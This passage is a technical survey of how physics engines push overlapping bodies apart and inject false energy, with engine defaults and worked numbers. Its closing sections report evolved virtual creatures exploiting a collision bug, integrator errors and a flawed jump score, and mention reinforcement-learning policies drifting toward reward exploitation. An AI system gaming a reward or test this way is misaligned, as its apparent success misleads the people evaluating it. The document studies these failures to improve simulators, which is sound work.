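With β = 0.2, h = 1/60 s and d = 10 cm, the required speed is 1.2 m/s. After one step the box is 8 cm deep, and the required speed has fallen to 0.96 m/s. The box is already moving faster than that, so it coasts out of the wall at 1.2 m/s. A 1 kg box gains 0.72 J. With β = 1, it leaves at 6 m/s with 18 J. All of this energy is false because the overlap held no potential energy before the push, whereas a compressed penalty spring would have held some.

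When the box is in a floor, gravity opposes the push. At 1.2 m/s the box can rise only about 7 cm, and the surface is 10 cm away, so it does not hop out. In a step-by-step calculation, the box is 2 cm below the surface after six steps and has slowed to less than the required speed, so the solver pushes it again. From then on it loses a fifth of its remaining depth at every step and rises slowly to the surface. By then its kinetic energy is gone, but the solver has raised it by 10 cm, which adds 0.98 J of potential energy.

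To leave the floor, the box needs an initial speed above √(2gd), and this requires a depth of

d > 2gh²/β²

At β = 0.2 and 60 steps a second, the threshold is roughly 14 cm. At β = 1, it is about 5 mm. With this setting, a box that starts 10 cm deep reaches the surface in a single step, still moving at 6 m/s, and rises about 1.8 m above the floor.

Erleben describes the same effect for a resting box that bounces off its support when the correction is too strong, and compares severe cases to a shock. Hodges warns that full correction adds a significant amount of energy and makes the simulation unstable. The contact code in *Game Physics* uses β = 0.25 and ignores the first 0.02 units of overlap, a tolerance that game programmers call slop. Slop keeps resting objects from jittering because the program leaves their last small overlap uncorrected. It has less effect on deep overlaps, and a slop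 of 2 cm would reduce the push on the box at 10 cm of overlap by only a fifth.

Engines can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by lowering β or by softening the constraint so that it tolerates some error. A lower β weakens the push but leaves bodies visibly embedded for longer. Erleben notes that softening removes kinetic energy and, when overdone, makes objects look sluggish.

### Shorter steps can help or hurt

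Erleben also suggests a shorter time step to reduce constraint errors. But Macklin, Müller and colleagues warn in *Unified Particle Physics for Real-Time Applications* that the false velocity of an overlapping particle grows as the step shrinks. Both are right because they describe different overlaps.

If the penetration depth is fixed in advance, shortening the time step to make the simulation more accurate also makes the push faster. With β = 0.2, the box 10 cm inside the floor leaves at 1.2 m/s when the step is 1/60 s and at 20 m/s when the step is 1 ms. At the higher speed, it has 278 times as much kinetic energy and would rise about 20 m.

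In a plain impact, the depth depends on the step. For a body that arrives at speed v it is d = uvh, where u, as for the ball on the spring floor, is the fraction of a step since the body crossed the surface. The push-out velocity is then

βd/h = βuv

and the time step cancels. Since β and u are at most 1, the body can't leave faster than it arrived. At β = 0.2 it leaves with at most a fifth of its speed and 4 percent of its energy. An impact that should have been perfectly inelastic acquires a slight bounce, but the energy balance stays negative.

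This limit assumes that the push is the only source of outward speed. For bouncy materials, the solver also targets a rebound speed of ev, where e is the coefficient of restitution. The limit still holds if the program uses the larger of the two speeds, but if it adds them, the body leaves at (e + βu)v. With e = 0.9, β = 0.2 and u close to 1, that is 1.1 times the arrival speed, so the body gains 21 percent in energy from an ordinary bounce.

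Otherwise, a net gain requires an overlap deeper than vh/β. At β = 0.2 this is the distance the body travels in five steps. Several things can produce such an overlap:

- **Joint motors.** A motor may press a foot into the floor while the solver, short of passes or faced with conflicting constraints, lets it sink a little further at every step. The motor does real work in the process. Pressing a 1 kg foot 10 cm deep with a force of 50 N takes 5 J. If the motor then lets go, a push with β = 1 gives the foot 18 J, of which 13 J is false. With β = 0.2 the foot gets back at most 0.72 J, and the manoeuvre wastes energy.
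- **Overlapping starting positions.** A designer may place two parts of a machine in the same space, or a user may drag one object into another, a case that Macklin and colleagues mention. No motor has done any work, so all the energy of the push is false.
- **Missed contacts.** If the program misses a contact for n steps in a row, the depth approaches nvh and the exit speed approaches nβv. The body gains energy once n exceeds 1/β.

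Larger time steps make some of these overlaps more likely, because bodies travel further between checks and the solver has larger errors to remove. But they make the push slower for an overlap of any given depth, so the total effect of changing the step depends on what causes the overlap.

Curved surfaces also cause penetration, because a body sliding along the inside of a bowl moves in a straight line during each step while the surface curves up in front of it. Erleben notes that some penetration always occurs on concave boundaries, however small the step. For a small ball moving at speed v in a bowl of radius R, the depth after one step of length h is about v²h²/2R. At 3 m/s in a bowl of 1 m radius, a step of 1/60 s gives a depth of 1.3 mm, and correcting it fully in one step would push the ball out at 0.075 m/s. With a step of one millisecond, the depth is 4.5 micrometres and the push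 is 0.0045 m/s.

| Cause of the overlap | Depth when the step is half as long | Push-out velocity when the step is half as long |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping starting positions | Unchanged | Doubled |
| Plain impact | Halved | Unchanged |
| Sliding along a curved surface | Quartered | Halved |

### A proof that the correction can fade away

Anitescu and Hart prove that, under certain conditions, the effect of the correction vanishes as the time step h shrinks. Their method removes the full overlap, which corresponds to β = 1. Unlike the simple push, it also includes every pair of bodies closer than a chosen distance, even if they aren't touching yet. Two bodies separated by a gap s can approach at a speed of up to s/h, which brings them just into contact at the end of the step. A body falling at speed v onto a flat table therefore stops at the surface instead of up to vh below it.

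The gap term also prevents a fault that Erleben describes in cruder look-ahead methods. These methods treat a future contact as if it already existed, which can leave an inelastic ball hanging in the air. If the chosen distance is too small, the solver may miss a collision. A follow-up paper, *Constraint Stabilization for Time-Stepping Approaches for Rigid Multibody Dynamics with Joints, Contact* (Anitescu, Miller and Hart, 2003), recommends setting the distance to the highest expected speed multiplied by the time step.

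What remains is the error from curvature. The solver predicts the new gap by assuming that it changes in proportion to the motion, and the true gap differs from this prediction by an amount proportional to (vh)². Anitescu and Hart's theorem turns this into a guarantee for the whole simulation. For all steps below some limit, the speeds stay bounded, and the overlap after each step satisfies

d ≤ Kv²h²

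where v measures the speed of the whole system and K does not depend on the step. The push-out velocity d/h is then at most Kv²h, so it shrinks in proportion to h.

Their proof also contains a bound on the energy that the correction can add. With M for the masses of the system and v for its velocities, vᵀMv is twice the kinetic energy, and in one step

new vᵀMv ≤ old vᵀMv + terms from external forces + c²(d/h)²

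where d is the largest constraint error and c is a constant. Only the last term comes from the correction. Inserting the bound on d shows that the term is at most c²K²v⁴h² per step. A simulation of T seconds has T/h steps, so the total is at most c²K²v⁴Th, with v now standing for the highest speed. Halving the step halves this ceiling. If the overlaps were of size vh instead, the term would be c²v² at each impact, however short the step.

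The theorem holds only if the bodies start without overlap, all impacts are perfectly inelastic, and the external forces are continuous and grow no faster than in proportion to position and speed. Friction must not be able to jam the bodies, as it can when a slider fits tightly on its rod. The distance between two bodies must also vary smoothly with their positions, at least for small overlaps. Smooth convex bodies meet this condition, both with each other and against a flat wall, but boxes do not, because of their edges and corners. Anitescu and Hart suggest approximating other shapes by smooth convex pieces and leave boxes to later work. The theorem also shows that a safe limit on the step exists but does not give its value. A robot made of boxes, with motors that can wedge a limb between two walls, may violate several of the theorem's conditions.

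The follow-up extends the result to any correction fraction β above 0 and up to 1. Each step keeps a share 1 − β of the old overlap and adds a new error proportional to v²h², so the overlap can build up to about 1/β times the new error. At β = 0.2, it can be five times as deep as with full correction. But each push corrects only a fraction β of that depth, which cancels the factor of five. Lowering β therefore does not lower the bound on the push when the overlap comes from curvature, though it does help when the overlap has another cause, such as a bad starting position.

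Anitescu and Hart warn about programs that change the time step during a simulation. When the overlap looks too large, such a program may cut the step h sharply to regain accuracy. The cut doesn't change the existing depth d, so d/h rises sharply and stability is no longer guaranteed. The theorem therefore limits how much shorter one step may be than the step before it. Where a sharp cut is unavoidable, they advise first moving the bodies apart directly until the error is small compared with the square of the new step.

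### Moving the box without changing its velocity

Moving bodies apart directly is called projection. The program shifts the box to the surface and leaves its velocity at zero, so the box gains no kinetic energy, only potential energy of mgΔz, where Δz is the height it was raised. For a 1 kg box lifted 10 cm, this is 0.98 J, regardless of the time step. The push at β = 1 gives the same box 18 J of kinetic energy with a step of 1/60 s and 5,000 J with a step of one millisecond.

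Erleben compares directions in which a program could shift an overlapping box. A horizontal shift leaves the potential energy unchanged, while a vertical or slanted one can raise it. When the box falls, the added energy becomes kinetic, and the box seems to gain speed for no reason. Ideally, a shift would never increase the potential energy, but Erleben knows of no general method that achieves this.

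The lift matters most in elastic impacts. Suppose a 1 kg ball is moving down at 3 m/s when the program detects it 5 cm below the surface. The solver reverses the velocity, keeping all 4.5 J of kinetic energy, and the program then lifts the ball 5 cm without slowing it. The ball gains 0.49 J, or 11 percent, in one bounce. A shorter time step does help here. With a step of one millisecond, the depth is at most 3 mm and the gain at most 0.03 J.

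Many game engines spread the shift over several steps using pseudo-velocities, a technique called split impulse. The solver keeps a second set of velocities that starts at zero in each step. It adds the push βd/h only to this set, uses it to move the bodies, and then discards it. With β = 0.2, a box 10 cm deep in the floor rises 2 cm in the first step, 1.6 cm in the second and so on, while its real velocity stays at zero. Erleben describes a related calculation as a "first order world", where force produces velocity instead of acceleration, so a body stops as soon as the force does.

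Any correction made after the bodies have moved can cause new overlaps, for instance by lifting a box into the one above it. Weinstein, Teran and Fedkiw, in *Dynamic Simulation of Articulated Rigid Bodies with Contact and Collision*, therefore correct joints in advance. Their program predicts where two connected bodies will be at the end of the step, calculates the impulses needed to bring the joint into its proper position, and only then moves the bodies. Another calculation removes any relative velocity that the joint does not allow, including the speed left over from the correction. The same calculation would not stop a box leaping off the floor, because a contact allows bodies to separate at any speed.

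### Position-based dynamics

Müller, Heidelberger and colleagues (2006), in *Position Based Dynamics*, developed a method for games that calculates velocity from the corrected positions, and used it to simulate cloth. An object consists of points, and at each step the program

1. predicts a new position for every point from its velocity,
2. shifts the predicted positions until they satisfy the constraints, and
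3. sets each velocity to (corrected position − old position) / h.

Müller and colleagues list control over the energy gains of explicit integration among the method's advantages, and call it unconditionally stable, meaning stable at any time step. As with the spring floor, a stable simulation can still have the wrong energy.

An ordinary landing causes no trouble. The point starts above the floor, and its predicted position is below it. The program finds where the path enters the floor and stops the point there. The point has still moved downward during the step, so the correction has only slowed its fall.

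If a point is already inside the floor when the step begins, its whole path lies below the surface, and the program instead moves it to the nearest point of the surface. Collision constraints have full stiffness, so this removes the entire overlap at once. The point moves by d and its new velocity is d/h, as with β = 1. A point resting 10 cm deep leaves at 6 m/s.

Macklin, Müller and colleagues analyse this case for a single particle that "pops" out of the ground, and also liken it to Baumgarte stabilization with a factor of 1. They report that this popping makes cloth bounce off the ground and prevents stacks from settling. Their remedy, pre-stabilization, corrects each particle's old position before the main calculation begins. It shifts the predicted position by the same amount, so the correction doesn't affect the velocity, which the program calculates from the difference between the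 two positions.

One or two passes are usually enough to remove the visible effects, but any remaining overlap is still converted into speed. If the passes remove 9 cm of the 10 cm overlap, the particle leaves at 0.6 m/s, with a hundredth of the kinetic energy it would otherwise have gained. Pre-stabilization still adds potential energy, because it lifts the particle to the surface.

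## How common physics engines limit the push-out

Most people who train a robot in simulation use an existing engine, whose developers have already chosen how to separate overlapping bodies. Users either adjust a few parameters or keep the defaults. We can compare the developers' choices using the same 1 kg box as before, at rest 10 cm inside a wall, with no gravity and a time step of 1/60 s. Correcting the full overlap in one step would push the box out at 6 m/s.

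### ODE

Users of Open Dynamics Engine set the correction fraction β through the error reduction parameter (ERP), which defaults to 0.2. The engine's manual recommends values between 0.1 and 0.8. With the default, the box leaves the wall at 1.2 m/s with 0.72 J of kinetic energy. With an ERP of 0.8, it leaves at 4.8 m/s with 11.5 J.

A second parameter, constraint force mixing (CFM), softens the contact. The solver then accepts a lower separating velocity when the contact force is large:

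separating velocity = ERP × d/h − CFM × force

Together, ERP and CFM act like an implicitly integrated spring and damper, with stiffness ERP/(h × CFM) and damping coefficient (1 − ERP)/CFM. Erin Catto recalls in *Soft Constraints*, a 2011 talk for game developers, that the two parameters looked like fudge factors at first.

The default CFM is 10⁻⁵ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision, which lowers the box's exit speed by less than 0.1 percent. Raising it to 1/60 would halve the exit speed, but the box would then sink 1.4 cm into the floor when resting under gravity, and a 10 kg box would sink 14 cm.

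ODE also has a maximum correcting velocity, which limits the push directly. It is infinite by default, and the manual suggests lowering it to keep deeply embedded objects from "popping". A limit of 0.1 m/s would leave the box with only 0.005 J, but the box would take a second to get out of the wall instead of five steps. Robot developers who use ODE in the Gazebo simulator can change all three settings through *ODEPhysics*, a ROS message format.

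Some of the manual's advice makes a simulation look better but its energy less accurate. For bodies that seem to bounce despite zero restitution, it suggests, among other fixes, a higher ERP, which hides the overlap sooner but pushes the bodies apart faster. The manual notes that ODE's faster solver is inaccurate for some systems, such as a robot with several legs on the ground, and recommends fewer contacts and weaker motors. It advises against using ODE for quantitative engineering.

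### Bullet

Bullet separates overlapping bodies in two ways. Baumgarte stabilization pushes them apart by changing their velocity, while split impulse shifts them without changing their real velocity. In the default settings of Bullet 3.24, as displayed by the source code index Rust Digger, split impulse is on, with a penetration threshold of 4 cm. The settings also include two correction fractions, both 0.2. According to comments in an older copy of the file, hosted by ROS, the first is for Baumgarte stabilization and the second for split impulse.

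Because of the threshold, Bullet directly changes the positions of bodies that overlap deeply, but pushes apart those that overlap only slightly. De Jong (2014), in *Rigid-Body Simulation Using Gaming Engines*, inferred the same division by comparing how a ball bounced in Bullet with how it bounced in separate programs for each method.

For the box in the wall, split impulse therefore corrects only part of the overlap. It reduces the depth from 10 cm to 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and finally 3.3 cm while the real velocity stays at zero. The depth is then below the threshold, so the next correction is an ordinary push, and the box leaves at 0.39 m/s with 0.08 J of false energy, about a ninth of the amount in ODE.

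The protection weakens as the time step gets shorter. When the penetration is just shallower than the threshold, the push can reach 0.48 m/s with a step of 1/60 s, but 8 m/s with a step of 1 ms. Shorter steps also make ordinary impacts shallower, so more of them fall below the threshold, where Bullet uses the push. A ball landing at 5 m/s can be 8 cm deep when first detected with a step of 1/60 s, but at most 5 mm deep with a step of 1 ms.

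### Box2D

Box2D, Catto's two-dimensional physics engine for games, has used several of these methods in turn. *Solver2D* (2024), his comparison of eight solvers, includes this history. The 2006 prototype used a Baumgarte push with a factor of 0.2, which would give our box the same 1.2 m/s as ODE. Catto says this method takes little computation but is crude, and warns that it can create energy and jitter. Version 1.0, released in 2007, replaced the push with pseudo-velocities, so objects that start out overlapping no longer fly apart.

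Version 3 uses soft contacts, which behave like damped springs. The user specifies a frequency in hertz and a damping ratio instead of a correction fraction. For a body at rest, Catto's formulas give a push-out velocity of

hω²d / (1 + 2ζωh + ω²h²)

where ω is 2π times the frequency and ζ is the damping ratio. With the values in Catto's sample code, 5 Hz and a damping ratio of 1, the box receives 0.71 m/s.

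The engine then removes this speed in a second pass, which Catto calls relaxation:

1. The solver applies the push, giving the 1 kg box an impulse of 0.71 N·s.
2. The engine moves the box at the resulting velocity, so it advances 1.2 cm.
3. The solver runs again without the push and finds that the box is separating at 0.71 m/s for no reason. It applies an impulse of −0.71 N·s, which brings the box to rest.

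A contact can't pull, but the second pass can still apply a negative impulse, because the solver only requires the total impulse in a step to be zero or more. It can therefore remove at most the impulse that the first pass added. The box keeps its new position and has no kinetic energy.

Relaxation also makes stiff contacts less risky. Catto recommends keeping the frequency at or below half the number of steps per second, which is 30 Hz for the box. This corresponds to θ = π, well beyond the limit of 2 for a penalty spring under semi-implicit Euler, but the soft contact stays stable because its formula is implicit. At 5 Hz, the contact removes 12 percent of the overlap per step and takes 19 steps to reduce a 10 cm overlap to less than 1 cm. At 30 Hz, it removes 58 percent per step. The first pass gives the box a velocity of 3.5 m/s, which the second pass removes. In practice, a stiffer contact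 can still cause jitter.

The main drawback is extra computation. By Catto's count, the plain Baumgarte solver goes through all the constraints 6 times per step, the version with pseudo-velocities 8 times, and the soft solver with relaxation and four sub-steps 10 times. According to the version 3.0 release notes (Box2D, 2024), the new solver handles larger stacks, longer chains and greater differences in mass than version 2.4, but is slightly worse at purely vertical stacks. Catto tested all eight solvers at 60 steps a second, including on scenes with significant overlap, and published the results as videos. The videos show differences in stability but contain no energy measurements.

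### MuJoCo

MuJoCo, which is popular in robotics research, also treats contacts as damped springs, but it has no relaxation pass. Its parameter solref contains a time constant τ, 0.02 s by default, and a damping ratio, 1 by default. For a body with a single deep contact and no other forces, the default settings give

outward acceleration = depth/τ² − 2 × outward speed/τ

unless the result is negative, in which case the contact does nothing.

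In the first step, the box gains a speed of hd/τ², so the spring removes a fraction (h/τ)² of the overlap. With τ = 0.02 s and a step of 1/60 s, this fraction would be 69 percent, and the box would leave at 4.2 m/s with 8.7 J. But a safeguard called refsafe, which is on by default, raises τ to at least twice the time step. This limits the fraction to a quarter, so the box leaves at 1.5 m/s with 1.1 J. The safeguard doesn't apply when users enter stiffness and damping directly, as negative numbers.

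Another parameter, solimp, controls how firmly the contact resists outside forces. By default, its value rises from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. At 0.95, the contact cancels 95 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, and the spring balances the remaining 5 percent. A resting body therefore sinks about 0.05gτ², whatever its mass. With the safeguard active at 60 steps a second, this depth is less than 1 mm. Raising τ to 0.1 s would reduce the exit speed of the box to 0.38 m/s, but resting bodies would sink 5 mm.

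MuJoCo's time constant is in seconds, so a shorter step doesn't keep increasing the push. At the engine's usual step of 2 ms, the box leaves at 1.9 m/s. The table below compares exit speeds at steps of 1/60 s and 1 ms, using the defaults for ODE, Bullet and MuJoCo.

| Engine | Exit speed, step of 1/60 s | Exit speed, step of 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| ODE | 1.2 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Bullet | 0.39 m/s | 6.6 m/s |
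| Box2D 3, after relaxation | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo | 1.5 m/s | 1.9 m/s |

At 60 steps a second, MuJoCo gives the box more speed than ODE does, but with 1 ms steps it gives less than a tenth of ODE's. Step length matters because engines increasingly divide each step into shorter ones. *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues) found that several small steps with one solver pass each work better than one large step with the same total number of passes. With four sub-steps and β fixed at 0.2, the speed a Baumgarte push gives our box would rise from 1.2 to 4.8 m/s.

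### PhysX and a limit of 100 m/s

PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, lets users set a maximum depenetration velocity, which limits the push as ODE's maximum correcting velocity does. The default is so high that it effectively sets no limit.

Many robotics researchers have used PhysX through Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of robots in parallel on one graphics processor. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of solver pass. Position iterations correct both velocity and overlap, while velocity iterations correct only velocity. The velocity iterations can therefore remove some of the speed added by the push-out, much like relaxation in Box2D. The exit speed depends on the number of iterations and the other contacts as well as on the limit.

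A recent project shows how high researchers set this limit in practice. Xu, Schulter and colleagues (2026), in *InterPrior*, trained simulated humanoids in Isaac Gym to pick up and move objects. They used a step of 1/60 s, four position iterations, one velocity iteration and a maximum depenetration velocity of 100, largely following earlier work. Isaac Gym measures lengths in metres, so the limit is 100 m/s. Without air resistance, a body leaving the floor at that speed would rise

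v²/2g = 100²/(2 × 9.81) ≈ 510 m

and stay in the air for about 20 seconds. Each kilogram would carry 5,000 J.

A push that removes the whole overlap in one step reaches the 100 m/s limit only if the overlap is at least 1.67 m. If each of the four position iterations acted as a separate sub-step, the overlap would still have to be at least 42 cm. Our box would stay at or below 24 m/s in either case, so the limit would never affect it. A limit of 1 m/s would keep the box's rise to about 5 cm and still get it out of the wall in six steps, or a tenth of a second.

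Xu and colleagues start each training episode from a frame of recorded human motion and randomly vary the positions of the person and the object. They also note that existing recordings contain spatial and physical inconsistencies. The person and the object may therefore overlap before the policy takes its first action, for example with a hand inside a chair.

They also keep surfaces slightly apart, with a rest offset of 0.01, or 1 cm, to reduce overlap, especially with thin objects. This makes objects effectively a little larger, but takes less computation than a more accurate solver. They observe that reinforcement learning on its own often drifts towards unnatural behaviour that exploits the reward, so they keep the policy close to one trained to imitate human motion. This discourages strange movements, including any that depend on a false push, but it doesn't change the physics. The limit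 of 100 m/s would allow a violent ejection, but it isn't evidence that one occurred or that a policy learned to use it.

Newton, a newer robotics engine developed by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research, offers a choice of solvers, including a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors and one that uses position-based dynamics. The same robot and overlap can therefore produce different exit speeds depending on the solver, so researchers need to name the solver as well as the engine when they publish results. Other engines avoid the problem by not allowing overlap.

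### Energy measurements in complete engines

The exit speeds above were calculated from formulas and settings for one box with one contact. Measurements of energy in complete engines are scarcer, and the most informative ones are old. De Jong's thesis, written with the European Space Agency, examined whether game engines could simulate nets for catching space debris. It tested the version of Bullet built into Blender 2.67, a 3D modelling program. That version was already behind the latest Bullet release in 2014.

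In the clearest test, a perfectly elastic ball bounced on a fixed surface with time steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 s. The ball should have returned to the same height every time, but in Bullet it gained energy, and shortening the step didn't make the result converge on the correct one. De Jong then simulated the same ball in separate programs that differed only in how they corrected the overlap. The error again didn't shrink with shorter steps under Baumgarte stabilization, but the motion converged when the program used a position shift after the impact instead. This is strong evidence that the push caused the error.

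The size of the error is also consistent with a program that adds the push to the rebound speed. The exit speed is then (e + βu)v at any time step. With e = 1 and β = 0.2, a bounce can raise the ball's energy by up to 44 percent, and by 21 percent on average if the timing is random. De Jong describes the gains in Bullet as pseudo-random, which would be expected if they depend on when the ball lands within a step.

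De Jong also filmed a real tennis ball with a high-speed camera. A simulation without overlap correction matched the film with a restitution of 0.73, but Bullet made the ball rebound too fast at the same value. Adding the push would raise the effective restitution to between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on timing. Lowering the setting to 0.6 brought Bullet closer to the film, but its results still varied between time steps of 10, 5 and 1 ms. They varied much more than repeated drops of the real ball, which agreed to within several centimetres. Calibrating restitution this way hides the average error but keeps the variation, which an optimizer could exploit.

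MSC Adams, a commercial engineering simulator, also gave poor results in a similar test with a bouncing squash ball. One of its contact models lost too much energy, and another became unstable after 1.1 seconds. De Jong still considered Bullet one of the most promising game engines for engineering, partly because game engines handle large numbers of contacts much faster than Adams.

A later comparison covers more engines but doesn't vary the step. Seabra, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Position Based Rigid Body Simulation*, published in 2023, tested the PhysX-based engine built into the game platform Unity, the commercial engine Havok, and their own position-based engine. They do not give version numbers for PhysX or Havok. When they dropped a flat, plate-like box and tracked its energy for 30 seconds, the results differed sharply:

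- In Unity, the energy kept rising, and the plate bounced higher and higher.
- In Havok, the energy rose at times, but the plate eventually settled into a low-energy state.
- In the position-based engine, the energy stayed nearly constant, with slight gains.

Seabra and colleagues suspect that Unity and Havok apply too much rotation when they use impulses to correct overlaps and rebounds. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because their test doesn't isolate the correction as de Jong's did. Bodies of this shape can also gain energy without any contact. According to ODE's manual, a long, thin box tumbling freely in ODE can spin faster and faster because the engine integrates rotation explicitly.

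The position-based engine conserved energy best of the three when simulating a hanging chain of 100 capsules with a heavy ball at the end. With 500 capsules and the same 20 sub-steps, its energy rose sharply. Seabra and colleagues attribute this to the method's velocity rule, which turns a large correction into a large speed. Their conclusion that the method shows no energy gains therefore holds only while the corrections stay small.

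They also built a pyramid of cubes that overlapped from the start. When the overlap was nearly half a cube's height, the top layers in Unity shot upwards. In the position-based engine, the pyramid came apart in the first step. The correction lifted the bottom cubes out of the floor and into the layer above, and the shortest way to separate the two layers was then sideways.

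## Evolved block creatures that launched themselves or blew apart

Seabra and colleagues built their overlapping pyramid on purpose, but an evolutionary search can produce a faulty contact without anybody planning it. This happened in two projects that bred very similar creatures under different contact models. In the first, creatures threw themselves into the air by striking their own bodies. In the second, some creatures blew apart.

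### The jumping creatures

The computer graphics researcher Karl Sims ran the first project on a parallel supercomputer. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the resulting animated block creatures, which swim, walk, jump, follow a target or fight over a green cube. Each creature consisted of rectangular blocks connected by joints. A network of simple computing elements received signals from sensors in the blocks and sent forces to the joints. The genome described both the blocks and the network, so body and controller evolved together. A population usually had 300 members, the best fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

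For jumping, Sims measured the greatest height that a creature's lowest part reached during the test, which lasted perhaps ten simulated seconds. An alternative score used that part's average height. Both scores reward a single violent launch, because doubling the launch speed quadruples the greatest height and doubles the time in the air. If the creature lands before the test ends, its average height over the test rises eightfold.

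Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that the jumping creatures exploited a bug in the code for collision detection and response. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error launched it into the air with unrealistic force. Sims fixed the bug, and later creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The account gives no heights or speeds.

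A creature can get a surprisingly high jump score without false energy. Lehman and colleagues also describe how Peter Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator. The first ones stood about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. These had a heavy head on top of a long pole, and they kicked off, toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their energy came from the kick and from their height at the start, so an energy balance would not have revealed the fault, which was in the score.

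### How Sims's simulator handled contact

Sims's program used impulses for fast collisions and penalty springs for slow ones. It integrated motion with a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which estimates the error at each step and adjusts the step size accordingly. It usually took one to five steps per frame of 1/30 s, so a step lasted 7 to 33 ms. If a step produced a new overlap deeper than a set tolerance, the program went back and shortened the step. This resembles Baraff's search for the moment of impact, except that it accepts a small overlap.

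Blocks that share a joint would collide constantly near it, so Sims let them overlap there. When testing whether two such blocks collided, the program ignored the half of the smaller block nearest the joint. The far half, including its corners, could still hit the larger block.

Some genomes produced creatures whose parts overlapped from the start. Before scoring a creature, the program ran a short simulation to separate any overlapping parts, and it discarded the creature if they still overlapped afterwards. This prevented creatures from gaining false energy from an overlapping starting position, but they could still force their parts together later in the test.

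Sims warned that evolution will inevitably find and exploit any bug that lets energy leak into the simulation, and even rounding errors. He considered this a lazy and often amusing, though not necessarily practical, way to debug a simulator. Hayles quotes his warning in *The Power of Simulation*, an essay on how people interpret the creatures.

### What could have supplied the energy

None of these accounts identifies which part of the contact code launched the creatures. Sims mentions a collection of outtakes called "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which includes unexpected methods of cheating, but he does not explain the jump either.

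When two parts of one body push on each other, the forces should be equal and opposite, so they can't move the body's centre of mass, however much false energy they add. Suppose a faulty contact drives apart two 0.5 kg blocks, one above the other, at 3 m/s each. The blocks gain 4.5 J, but their centre of mass stays where it was. To jump, the creature must also push against the floor. If the lower block rebounds from a perfectly elastic floor, both blocks travel upwards at 3 m/s and the creature rises 46 cm. If the lower block stops when it hits the floor, the joint between the blocks pulls them to a common speed of 1.5 m/s, and they rise 11 cm.

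Alternatively, the program may have applied unequal forces to the two parts, so that a creature could take off without pushing against anything. Hayles writes that some of Sims's creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them, and blames a bug in how the simulated physics conserved momentum. That would fit unequal forces, but Hayles cites no source and may be describing different creatures from the jumpers. Rerunning a jumper without gravity or a floor would have shown whether the forces were unequal, because its centre of mass would start to move only if they were.

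Even with equal forces, a simulator that mixes impulses and springs can gain energy in several ways. Suppose an impulse stops two blocks when they already overlap by 1 cm. Their speed is now low, so the program switches to a penalty spring, which starts out compressed. With a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the spring releases ½kd² = 0.5 J that nothing put in. The tolerance on overlap limits this gain. At a depth of 1 mm, the gain would be only 0.005 J, far too little to launch a 1 kg creature unless it happened many times.

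Corners are a more likely cause, because they leave the direction of the push uncertain. When two flat faces meet, the program can separate them along a line perpendicular to both. When two corners overlap, several directions may look about equally good, and a slight rotation can change which one the program picks. If the measured depth also jumps from 1 mm to 1 cm, the energy stored in the spring rises a hundredfold without the creature doing any work. Anitescu and Hart excluded boxes from their proof for a related reason. Friction is another possible cause, since some simple friction formulas create energy.

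All of this is conjecture, partly because the contact model that Sims published may not be the one with the bug. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator first used a simple Euler method, whereas the published version used the more accurate Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method. Sims may also have revised the contact code before publication.

### Swimmers that exploited the integrator

The Euler rule caused a separate problem unrelated to contact. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked well for ordinary motion, but its errors could build up in fast motion. Some creatures bred for swimming drove themselves through the water at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly.

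Small parts may have been especially useful because of the way Sims simulated water. Each exposed face of a block met a drag force proportional to its area and to its speed at right angles to the face. Drag therefore acts as a damper, which can add energy when ch/m is above 2, where c is the drag coefficient, h the time step and m the mass. For a cube, c grows with the square of the side length and m with its third power. A cube with sides one tenth as long therefore has ten times the ch/m, so a time step that is safe for the trunk may be too long for a small flipper. Lehman and colleagues don't identify drag as the cause, and fast rotation could also produce errors.

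Fixing the collision code would not have stopped these swimmers, and a better integrator would not necessarily have stopped the jumpers.

### The exploding creatures

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) describes a reconstruction of Sims's system on ordinary PCs. Taylor and Massey used MathEngine, a commercial physics engine made by their employer at the time. It had a constraint solver with Baumgarte stabilization for both joints and contacts, instead of springs and impulses.

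Most of the evolutionary procedure followed Sims, with populations of about 300 and runs of 50 to 100 generations. Since the best fifth passed unchanged into the next generation, a run produced roughly 12,000 to 24,000 different creatures. The physics differed in more respects than the solver:

- **Shape.** The body parts were cylinders with rounded ends, which make collision detection faster. They have no corners, so the corner contact that launched Sims's creatures couldn't occur.
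- **Joints.** The controller chose a target orientation for each joint, and an actuator turned the joint towards it, much like a spring with a damper. Sims's controllers had set the forces directly.
- **Time step.** The engine usually advanced by 0.05 s at a time. Even Sims's longest typical step was a third shorter.

Taylor and Massey tried several ways to limit the forces on the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements with forces and velocities too great for the engine to resolve at this time step. Numerical errors then accumulated until the solver failed to converge, meaning that it found no set of impulses that satisfied all the constraints. The integrator produced incorrect velocities, and the body parts appeared to blow apart in random directions, after which the creature could not recover. A shorter time step would have helped, but it would also have lengthened runs that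 already took four to eight hours.

The actuators may have contributed. If the engine calculated their torque from the old joint angle, a springy joint had the same kind of stability limit as a spring floor:

h√(κ/I) < 2

where κ is the stiffness of the joint in newton metres per radian and I is the limb's moment of inertia. For a rod that weighs 0.1 kg, is 20 cm long and turns about one end, I is about 0.0013 kg·m². With a step of 0.05 s, the joint becomes unstable above a stiffness of 2.1 N·m per radian. With a step of 0.01 s, the limit would be about 53. Evolution also controlled the size of the limbs, so a mutation that shortened a limb could push an otherwise safe actuator over the limit. Taylor and Massey don't state the stiffness they used, but they note that newer actuators in MathEngine and Havok gave far more control and stability.

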